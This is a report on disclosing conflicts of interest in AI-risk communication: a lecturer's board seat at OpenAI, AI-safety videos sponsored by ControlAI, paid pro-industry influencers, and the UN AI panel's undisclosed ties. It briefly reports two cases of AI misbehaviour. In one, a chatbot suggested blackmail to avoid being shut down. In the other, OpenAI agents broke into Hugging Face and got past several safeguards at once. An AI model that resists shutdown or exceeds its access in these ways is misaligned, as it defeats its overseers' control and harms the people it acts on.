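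Wiblin's statement that Christiano was speaking as an individual doesn't address this problem. It means that OpenAI is not bound by what he says and that listeners should not report his forecasts as the company's, which is useful to know, especially when headlines call him an "OpenAI board member". But it doesn't change his duties to the Foundation, the Foundation's shares in the company, or anything he may own. Wiblin was right to list Christiano's roles first, because "speaking personally" on its own could leave an audience thinking that there was nothing to declare.

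Some critics go further and treat such warnings as marketing, or as insincere. Dir.bg relayed an argument from the website Futurism that researchers who believed their industry might exterminate humanity would do far more to stop it. Christiano explained in his September statement that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Whether joining was wise depends on how much power the safety committee has, which outsiders can't yet judge. He seems to accept this, since he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

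The marketing theory is weaker. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about these fears, which would make no sense if the fears were marketing. That argument is about employees, and a board member has more freedom. Still, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has publicly blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for an attack on its chief executive's home, so the company is unlikely to have wanted a board member to tell an audience that AI would probably kill them.

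A subtler interest, which is harder to dismiss, concerns the remedies Christiano proposed in the third lecture. They included shared standards and international coordination, and rules that bind every developer would hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone while its rivals carried on. A lecturer who proposes such rules therefore has a reason to mention the board seat at that point in the talk, where it bears on the advice, as well as in the biography. This interest is not an argument against the rules, which many people with no connection to OpenAI also support.

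The warning soon spread beyond the people who might have read that biography. On 11 November, the day of the third lecture, Hinton called what he had heard from Christiano "terrifying" and said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders that Friday, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Officials who heard the forecast second-hand would need to be told about both Christiano's ties and Hinton's.

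## Science videos paid for by AI campaign groups and industry

A campaign group can reach far more people than a lecture does by paying a presenter whom viewers already trust. In October 2025 the YouTube science channel SciShow, which has more than 8 million subscribers, released "We've Lost Control of AI", presented by the author and science communicator Hank Green. Its sponsor was ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the episode had 1.8 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total.

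### ControlAI's part in the episode

ControlAI publicly acknowledged its involvement, posting on Bluesky on 31 October about a new video that "we partnered with SciShow on" (ControlAI, 2025). The episode also mentioned the group, and critics easily identified it as the sponsor. But "partnered" is vaguer than "paid", and the announcement does not mention a fee, who wrote the script, or whether ControlAI could change it.

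The group was lobbying on the same subject at the time. In the two weeks after the announcement, it reported that the number of British politicians backing its campaign for binding regulation had risen from 85 to more than 90. It also promoted a joint statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which had over 100,000 signatures.

ControlAI helped write at least one other video. *RA x ControlAI video*, which introduces a film by the YouTube channel Rational Animations, credits the script to Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, working with ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti. It also mentions "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration from ControlAI". This note makes clear that the film is a joint production. SciShow may have given its sponsor less influence over the script, but viewers would need a similar note to know that.

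SciShow has also worked with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI. At the top of the description for *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, SciShow discloses that it produced the episode "in partnership with" FLI, then links to an FLI article on why people can't just switch off a dangerous AI. The description also links to a list of sources, so viewers can check the claims. It presents FLI as a place to learn more about AI but doesn't mention the group's campaigns.

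### The disputed claims

The harshest criticism came from a software professional working in the field since the 1980s. In *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, he said the episode contained a false historical comparison, selective quotation and misleading examples. He posted a long list of sources with a later video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*.

He objected mainly to a comparison between the development of AI and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By his dates, the project began in June 1942 and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, just over three years later. Even counting from the announcement of nuclear fission in January 1939, the bomb took less than seven years. These dates are right, but the comparison depends on which date is used for the start of AI. Researchers described the first artificial neural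 networks in the 1940s, and counting from then would make AI's development very slow. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. The comparison is debatable, but calling it "lying" is too strong.

He also objected that the episode left out the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 statement whose signatories include the chemist Jennifer Doudna and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz. It covers disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The objection is fair, because a viewer who heard only about loss of control would get a narrow idea of what worries eminent people. But the statement also warns that meaningful human control of AI may become increasingly difficult, so quoting it would have supported the episode too.

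Green did quote an older text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Zebras all the way down*, an unfinished blog post on fromjason.xyz, points out that Green dropped the word "extinction" and spoke only of the risk "of AI". The blogger's transcription supports this, and the change made the signatories sound less alarmed than they were. The omission is also poor evidence that the sponsor, ControlAI, dictated the script, since ControlAI asks politicians to acknowledge the risk of extinction.

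The blogger's more serious complaint was that all of the episode's evidence came from Anthropic, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety. If he is right, the sponsor was also one of the episode's sources and could have influenced the script without editing it.

Two smaller disputes concern AI companies' own results. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The critic cited a report that the organisers had rebuked the company. OpenAI had arranged its own marking, so its result was not official. But the Olympiad's markers gave a Google DeepMind system the same score, so the rebuke is no reason to doubt that AI had reached that level.

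The other dispute is about a biological weapons test of Anthropic's model Claude. The critic objected that Anthropic had disabled Claude's safeguards for the test. Anthropic does test versions of its models without the usual safeguards to learn what they can do. Such a test is relevant to what could happen if someone got around the safeguards. It doesn't show how the public chatbot would answer, and a careful script would explain the difference.

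The critic goes too far in calling the episode industry propaganda. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build. In *Superintelligent AI*, an interview with a science YouTuber called Dave, Miotti argued that a ban would cost those companies much of their valuation. Miotti has an interest in saying this, but the industry's hostility to "doomers" supports his claim. The critic also argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which could be true even if ControlAI isn't working for the industry.

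Green replied in a statement to the Inquirer but did not address the individual claims. He said he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of opinions on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. His guests had included critics of AI companies' hype, Senator Bernie Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about how superintelligent AI could kill everyone. "I take all of these points of view seriously," he wrote.

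This is a better response to the suspicion that ControlAI bought Green's opinion than to the complaint about the episode, because interviews on a personal channel may not reach people who watched only SciShow. Green also wrote that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he called himself a very optimistic person. Viewers of an episode called "We've Lost Control of AI" would probably have wanted to know that its presenter was so unsure.

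### Other safety funding for creators

ControlAI has paid for other videos, including a 2025 collaboration that drew 1.6 million views. Videos from its partnerships have titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Miotti told the Inquirer that the public is largely unaware of the problem and gets much of its information from online creators.

Viewers sometimes can't tell whether a video is sponsored. The description of Goldenberg's *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, a MinuteEarth episode, opens with a call to "take action to prevent the AI apocalypse" and a link to ControlAI's campaign. It credits the animators and cites eight publications, but names no sponsor. ControlAI may have paid nothing, in which case the link only reflects what the makers believe.

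The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded 30 projects through its Digital Media Accelerator since launching it in 2025, and plans to spend US$100,000 a month, according to the program's application form. FLI says every creator it funds must disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos on the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents, and how people could lose control of advanced AI.

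The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of paying for individual videos. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first group, 11 people from more than 150 applicants, met in the San Francisco area from January to March 2026. *Meet the Fellows* introduced a second group of 14. During the eight weeks of the first programme, 60% of the fellows' output had to concern AI's effects on society. The rule did not prescribe a conclusion, and content about workplace automation counted as much as content about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about jobs. But a fundraising page on the funding platform Manifund lists ControlAI among the programme's partners, so one of the organisations helping to train the creators also buys videos.

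Short videos can be cheap to make. Akshyae Singh, who leads the fellowship, asked for $55,000 in a Manifund proposal to have 100 creators make about 275 videos, or about $200 each. He projected 11 to 14 million views. Animation costs much more. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* reports that Rational Animations had received about $4.4 million, mostly from grants.

The same post suggests that donors compare channels by multiplying the minutes people spend watching by ratings for the audience, for how well the video conveys its message, and for how closely that message matches the donor's values, then dividing by the cost. The values rating runs from 1 for the message the donor most wants to spread to -1 for its opposite. An accurate video that left viewers undecided could score close to zero. The method is one writer's first attempt and lets donors enter their own ratings, but it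 would favour creators who already agree with the donor.

Creators can also benefit from alarming viewers even when they have no sponsor. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

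### Creators on the industry's side

The AI industry's political groups have far more money than FLI's programme for creators. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign organisation that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups. That balance equals about 26 years of FLI's planned spending on creators, although the super PAC's money is mainly for elections. The safety movement also has wealthy donors, who have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on research groups and other efforts to persuade elite institutions.

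Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, works on issues instead of candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the group's plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign promoting the industry's agenda, especially federal rules in place of state ones. The group doesn't have to name its donors.

In November 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, published evidence that industry-backed groups had also used influencers. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on its news site Model Republic, reported that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid over more than a year. They endorsed and linked to articles that mostly favoured the industry, including defences of selling AI chips to China and attacks on "AI doomers". The payments appear to have come through Urban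 Legend, an influencer marketing company. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, and others had links to Innovation Council Action, a group connected to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* added that the influencers who supported the chip sales had 14 million followers, and reported no conclusive link between the campaigns and Nvidia, the chipmaker that stood to gain. Urban Legend seemed to change how its web links worked after the Midas Project contacted it, which looks suspicious but doesn't show who paid whom. Cybernews stated in its opening that the groups had paid the influencers, while the watchdog said only that this was "likely".

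The Midas Project also has an interest here, because it works on AI safety and the posts attacked people with similar concerns. That is a reason to check its published data. If its findings hold, the undisclosed posts were much less open than SciShow's episode, which at least named its sponsor. FLI's written requirement to disclose is also better than no requirement, though some of its creators may not follow it.

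### What the labels and codes cover

YouTube relies on creators to report paid promotion. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* says that when they do, YouTube shows a notice at the start of the video. It defines a sponsored video as one that a "company" has financed in whole or in part, and it mentions promoting a sponsor's "message" as well as its brand or product. That message could easily be political, but a creator who reads the definitions literally might decide that a nonprofit isn't a company. Even when a creator reports the promotion, the standard notice, "Includes paid promotion", doesn't name the sponsor.

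In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Under its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, people who endorse a product should disclose any connection with the seller that viewers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. In the guides, "product" can also mean a company or a whole industry, so an influencer who takes money to praise Nvidia's chips could be covered.

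A video calling for a law fits the FTC's rules much less well. ControlAI sells no product, the FTC has limited power over nonprofits, and American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. The FTC would therefore find it easier to act against paid praise for the AI industry than against paid warnings about it. An industry group could still argue that its influencers were expressing political opinions, particularly when they attacked a bill or its supporters.

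In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* that no federal rule required influencers to disclose payments for political posts. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit, has asked the Federal Election Commission to adopt one. Semafor reported in *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse* that federal campaigns keep this spending secret, because the Federal Trade Commission polices hidden advertising while the Election Commission is responsible for political money.

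California does have such a law, passed in 2023, which covers posts about candidates and ballot measures. Influencers must say that a post is sponsored and who paid for it, and the political groups that hire them must tell them about this requirement. In 2026 the billionaire Tom Steyer's campaign for governor paid $25,000 to The Shade Room, an Instagram gossip account with 28 million followers. On 15 May the account promoted Steyer's criticism of a media merger, and six days later it added a note to the post. The campaign also paid the influencer Carlos Eduardo Espina $400,000. The state regulator investigated undisclosed posts for Steyer but closed the case without fines, according to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026). The law would not normally apply to a video about AI that mentions no candidate or ballot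 measure.

The UK's code for non-broadcast advertising, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, comes closer to covering paid advocacy. It applies to advertisements for causes as well as products, but exempts those whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. Advertisements must be recognisable as advertisements. A creator's video normally counts as one if the advertiser both paid for it and had control over the content. If the advertiser only paid, the arrangement counts as sponsorship, which the code does not cover.

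Under that test, whether a ControlAI video counts as an advertisement depends mostly on who had the final say over the script. ControlAI gave rounds of feedback on Rational Animations' film, so the film might count as an advertisement if the group also paid for it. SciShow's episode would not count if the channel kept full control. British viewers of both could reasonably assume the opposite, because SciShow's episode is the one that people call sponsored.

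The rules for British television are much stricter. The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on television, including advertisements that aim to change the law. Neither ControlAI nor Build American AI could buy a 30-second advertisement on a commercial channel to support or oppose a ban on superintelligence. But either group could pay a YouTuber to make a 15-minute video that people in Britain can watch on their televisions.

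### Sponsors that want a law

Viewers know that most sponsors of science videos want to sell a product, such as mattresses or language courses, and the advertisement usually has nothing to do with the science. In the SciShow episode, the sponsor's cause was also the subject of the lesson. A viewer used to ordinary sponsorship could see the word "sponsored" and still assume that the sponsor had no stake in whether the lesson was right.

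The word "nonprofit" may make this misunderstanding more likely, because it suggests that the sponsor has nothing to gain. ControlAI can benefit from a video without making money from it, because it gains if viewers sign its statement, write to a politician or come to support a ban. Build American AI can also benefit without making money from a video, and its name doesn't show that it represents people with large investments in AI companies.

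Dave, the YouTuber who interviewed Miotti, was clearer about this. He reminded viewers that he had directed them to ControlAI in an earlier video, and explained that the group wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. He said he did not know exactly where he stood. Viewers could therefore tell what Miotti was campaigning for, but they would also need to know whether ControlAI had paid Dave.

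Even people who share a sponsor's concerns can find its involvement awkward. In the discussion of *RA x ControlAI video* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter praised the film but wished it had ended with a general account of what people can do about AI risk instead of an appeal to support ControlAI. The commenter thought a general ending would have been less likely to betray viewers' trust later. Another asked whether the objection was specific to ControlAI or would apply to any organisation.

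It would apply to any organisation promoting a law, but there is no need to ban such appeals if the video explains them. For the SciShow episode, Green could have said: "ControlAI paid for this video. It campaigns for a law to ban superintelligent AI." A third sentence could have said who approved the script. Funders could put this wording in their contracts, as FLI already does with its requirement to disclose support. Experiments on disclosure give some idea of how viewers might react. The sentences would be worth including even if they changed nobody's mind, because without them a viewer cannot tell a science lesson from part of a campaign.

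## The UN scientific panel on AI and its members' interests

People who distrust both AI companies and campaign groups might prefer to hear about AI risk from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise research for governments and the public, and its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, present the results at public briefings. The panel doesn't vet individual talks, but lecturers can cite its reports and audiences can check claims against them. Members must declare their conflicts of interest to the UN. The panel's first report, in July 2026, did not include those declarations, and in September a news outlet reported that the panel had ties to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

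### How the UN chose the members

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for one report a year, which should be useful to policymakers without recommending policies, and for shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel does not cover military uses of AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers or governments. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

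The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that disclosure became a firm requirement only during the negotiations. The resolution contains no rule on who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member should stand aside.

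It is stricter about donors. It invites governments, companies and foundations to support the panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public". An AI company could therefore help fund the panel if its contribution were made public.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended 40 people for the panel in February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them for terms starting on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. The ITU also runs the AI for Good summit, which technology companies sponsor, so it had relationships with some candidates' employers.

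The United States objected that the UN had chosen the panel in a "nontransparent way." Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Governments were therefore worried about members' ties to states as well as to companies.

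### What the members' biographies reveal

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each member. Eleven of the 40 name a company that the member works for, runs or helped to found, leaving aside Ressa's news organisation, Rappler:

| Member | Role at a company | Other post in the biography |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | None |
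| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | Former member of a French government AI commission |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta | Programme chair of an AI conference |
| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce | Professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank | Chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission |
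| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief scientist of Multiverse Computing | Professor of physics |
| Tuka Alhanai | Founding partner at Ghamut | Researcher at New York University Abu Dhabi |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Chief executive of CoastGIS | None |
| Vukosi Marivate | Co-founder of Lelapa AI | Professor at the University of Pretoria |
| Piotr Sankowski | Co-founder of MIM Solutions | Director of the IDEAS Research Institute |
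| Jian Wang | Founder of Alibaba Cloud | Director of Zhejiang Lab |

Only the first four have their main job at a large American technology company. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence with these four on it, because critics have accused some of the companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

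The panel members' biographies are meant as introductions and don't mention shares, grants or fees, so they are a poor substitute for declarations of interest. The biography of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore mentions "multiple boards" without naming them. Bengio's lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, but doesn't name its funders. In July the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a menu entry for the biographies but none for declarations of interest.

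Some relevant interests are not financial. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, an earlier review of research on AI risk. Ressa openly told the General Assembly in June that the panel had relied on it as an important source. Scientists on expert bodies often assess their own earlier work because they have written much of the literature. A full declaration of interests would include such work, so that readers of the panel's report would not have to look for it in the transcript of a three-hour meeting.

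### Safeguards inside the panel

At that meeting the European Union noted that many panel members were affiliated with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice and kept those organisations out of its internal discussions. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa replied that members disclose conflicts continually and that the panel has confidentiality arrangements, limits the roles of people who support its work, and restricts access to meetings and documents. If anyone suspects undue influence, she said, "we're very transparent about it among the panel".

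Most of these measures stop outsiders from interfering. They do much less about members' own interests, and Ressa did not mention recusal. Bengio said that members had ranked seven working groups and chosen where they could contribute most. They could also attend all the other groups' meetings and read their drafts. Neither co-chair described a rule barring a company's employee from working on a passage about that company.

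The drafting process gives some protection. Any member could challenge wording or add evidence, and at the end each could refuse to endorse the text and have that recorded, though nobody did. A Meta employee who tried to soften a finding about Meta would have had to persuade dozens of colleagues from other institutions. The process offers less protection against an assumption most members share, because it might not occur to anyone to challenge it.

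According to Oweke, the panel also has to write its own rules of procedure because governments could not agree on detailed ones. Its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs write the rules and then administer them. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member governments decides the conflict-of-interest policy. This gives governments more influence over the scientists, but it also means that the people running those bodies do not write the rules that govern their own interests.

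### The July critique

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. The report described the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that readers had no way of checking this.

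The panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It had not published how much each gave, whether the support was money or help in kind, or what conditions came with it. It also had not published any member's declaration of interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these gaps were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

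Tucker and colleagues also questioned how the panel had chosen its evidence and priorities. The report warned that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on developers' test results. It also gave more space to catastrophic risks than to the harms of existing AI systems, an emphasis that matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt those members' integrity, but they argued that readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected the evidence or the panel's membership, because the panel had not explained how it ranked the topics.

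They made five proposals:

- Publish the method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
- Publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation, evidence submitted to the panel, and its responses to expert feedback.
- Present competing scientific views where there is no consensus, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
- Publish every member's declaration of interests and the amounts and conditions of all funding, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal.
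- Pool donations so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the panel from its secretariat in the UN's digital office, which has policy aims of its own.

Publishing the declarations would be the easiest of these, because members already have to disclose their conflicts to the UN. The panel could start with its 40 existing disclosures and ask members to fill any gaps. Publishing records of deliberation is harder to justify. Members may speak more freely if their employers and governments can't read what they said, and the confidentiality arrangements Ressa described may help protect them from pressure.

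The critics had interests too, and disclosed several. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The critics' laboratory, the AI Policy Lab, had grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. An editor added in a note that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network. This is a good example of disclosure because all of it appears at the end of the article. The article left out the AI Policy Lab's *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025), which shows that the laboratory had tried to influence the panel's design before the panel existed. The critics also gave no amounts for their grants, although a short opinion article needs less detail than a report meant to guide governments.

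### The Byline Times investigation

On 21 September the panel published its first brief, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found that the agents had pursued a goal their developers had not given them, and that several layers of safeguards had failed at once. Bengio said the incident raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents.

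Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", namely OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgement of conflicts of interest was not an admission that the panel's findings were biased.

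A tie to a company's funder is harder to spot than a job at the company. Geoffrey Hinton, who is not on the panel, received a gift from the foundation of an early Anthropic investor, for example. A reader could spot such a tie from a scientist's biography only if it listed the laboratory's donors and the reader knew what else those donors had financed.

It is also hard to predict how such a tie would influence a scientist. Any ties to OpenAI's funders did not stop the panel from criticising the company in its September brief. But a donor who had backed Anthropic might not mind criticism of a rival, and a donor worried about loss of control might welcome the brief's conclusions. Readers can consider these possibilities only if they know which donors support which members.

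Published declarations would also have made it easy to test the UN's procedure. If members declared the ties that Ahmed reported, the UN knew about them and appointed the members anyway, perhaps for good reasons. If they did not, either the members broke the disclosure rule or the UN never made clear that the rule covered a donor's other investments, and these problems would need different remedies.

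### Three systems for experts' declarations

Other international bodies have dealt with the same problem for years. Tucker and colleagues compare the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the IPCC, which differ mainly in how much the public can see. The case of an expert who owns shares in a company whose product is under review helps to show the difference.

At the EMA, which assesses medicines for the European Union, the expert would enter the shares on a standard form, along with any jobs, consultancies and grants. Experts renew the form every year and update it when something changes. The agency publishes it in a searchable database and compares it with the agenda before each meeting. Current shares in a drug company would normally rule the expert out. An expert with a weaker tie might have to leave the room for one item, and the minutes of the agency's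 main committees list such restrictions. Outsiders can therefore compare the form with other public records and check the minutes to see whether the agency acted on it.

The WHO asks experts to declare their interests on a form before a particular meeting or project. The form covers current investments and roughly the last four years of paid work and research support. WHO staff then decide whether the expert can take part fully, partly or not at all. The organisation tells the other participants about relevant interests and usually summarises them in the published report. For groups that write health guidelines, it also publishes the proposed members' names and biographies in advance so that the public can object. Outsiders can see which interests the WHO thought relevant and often what it did about them, but they generally can't see the original form, so it is difficult for them to notice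 anything the staff overlooked.

The IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest disclosure forms confidential. Authors and officials disclose their interests before appointment and update them later, and a committee of senior IPCC officials and legal experts from its parent UN organisations oversees the process. An author with a conflict must resolve it, for instance by selling shares, or give up the role. In exceptional cases, the IPCC can keep someone whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict, but it must then make the conflict public. Outsiders can read the policy and learn about these exceptions, but they have to trust the committee about everyone else.

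The AI panel's system is closest to the IPCC's, because members disclose their interests privately. But the panel has not announced a committee to review those interests, so the public can't see the forms and doesn't know whom to trust to check them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the disclosures in full, as the EMA does, because the panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few companies.

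Outsiders can check disclosures that are published, as a recent dispute about other UN experts shows. UN Watch (2026), a campaign group that is highly critical of the UN, compared the annual disclosures of the UN's human rights experts with American tax filings and grant records. It reported that the experts had left out $11.8 million in money and other support, from a total of about $88 million. Some of the differences may have innocent explanations, such as a grant to a university that covered several projects. Because the disclosures are public, anyone who doubts UN Watch's figures can compare the same records.

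The case also shows a drawback of publishing the data. UN Watch used it to attack experts whose politics it opposes, and a company or government could do the same to a member of the AI panel who published an unwelcome finding. Some good candidates might therefore decline to serve, but the panel had 65 candidates for every place, so it could probably replace most of them.

### Excluding experts with ties

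Defenders of such panels usually reply that a body without any industry ties would know too little about AI, and they are largely right. At the launch of the preliminary report, Ressa said that private companies had produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 (United Nations). She added that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what the developers choose to share. Universities would not supply many experts without ties either, since most of the computer science professors whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could trace had some past or present company tie.

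Banning every tie would therefore be a mistake. The United Nations University (2025), the UN's research institute, recommended that scientific panels include private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. This advice is sensible but difficult to follow. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the world's science academies, offers "no easy solutions" and warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

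The argument is much weaker against a narrower rule that excludes only the four people with main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel would still have 36 members. Excluding all eleven people in the table would leave 29, but would remove three of the panel's eight African members. In countries with few well-funded research posts, a scientist may need to start a company or work for a foreign one to do AI research. A rule against company ties could therefore make the panel less dependent on industry but more dependent on universities in rich countries.

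The European Union has a stricter rule for its scientific panel on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under a regulation from the European Commission (2025), the panel's experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems. The Act also requires them to publish declarations of interests. The European Commission explains that these experts support enforcement of the law, so their advice could contribute to a fine for a company. The UN panel only summarises research, so an employee of Microsoft or Meta can do less damage there. But its reports are meant to give every government the same starting point, including governments that have no experts to notice a slanted summary.

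Neither version of the argument justifies keeping declarations private, because publishing them excludes nobody. Neither version justifies letting people draft passages about their own employers, either. The founding resolution allows the panel to consult outside experts informally, so a company's scientists could explain their test results without helping to write the conclusions. The EU asked in June how the panel would keep such consultations transparent. The panel could list everyone it consulted, with their employers, at the back of each report.

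## Philosophers' 2026 call for disclosure, and rules for academics who speak in public

AI companies have been recruiting philosophers, a trend that Philosophy Now's *News* (2026) called a "jobs bonanza" in its headline. Company money also reaches philosophers through research centres, fellowships and consulting. In July 2026 two philosophers of science at the University of California, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors declare such ties. The letter concerns papers, but they also pointed out that biomedical researchers disclose funding in individual talks. Economists had a similar argument after the 2008 financial crisis, and the rules they adopted mention broadcasts and newspaper articles as well as journals.

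### What the letter asks

*An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, reproduces the letter's main request, which is that every philosophy journal require authors to disclose any potential conflict of interest that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. The financial ties to be disclosed include jobs, consultancies, grants and investments. The non-financial ones include current and former affiliations, unpaid writing or consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

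The letter notes that *Science* and *Nature* already ask for a similar range of disclosures. It is sensible to include access to models, because philosophers need less money than laboratory scientists. Someone who writes about how chatbots reason might take no money from a company but still depend on it for access to an unreleased system.

The letter also calls for "retroactive disclosures" on published papers and raises the possibility of correcting or retracting papers whose authors failed to disclose a tie. The philosopher Victor Kumar objected to both in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). He argued that retroactive disclosure backdates a norm that authors did not know about when they submitted their work, and that a correction might be enough. He is right about retraction, which would be a harsh penalty for breaking a rule that did not yet exist. But adding an old grant to an old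 paper need not be a penalty, and it would help readers just as much as a declaration on a new one.

About 170 people had signed the letter when O'Connor and Callender described it on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One of them, Patrick Lin, said he was "squarely in the population this letter has in view".

### What journals already required, and what they have done since

O'Connor and Callender overstated the case, at least for journals, when they wrote that norms on disclosure in philosophy were "basically non-existent". Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*, which gives the rules of the journal *Philosophy of Science*, already required authors to declare all restricted funding (money whose source limits how the recipient may use it) from the past 36 months, whether or not it paid for the paper. Authors must also report unrestricted money and other relationships that could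 reasonably seem relevant, and the journal normally publishes the declarations with the article. Callender is president of the Philosophy of Science Association, according to NTU's *Keynotes*, and the association's own journal does most of what the letter asks.

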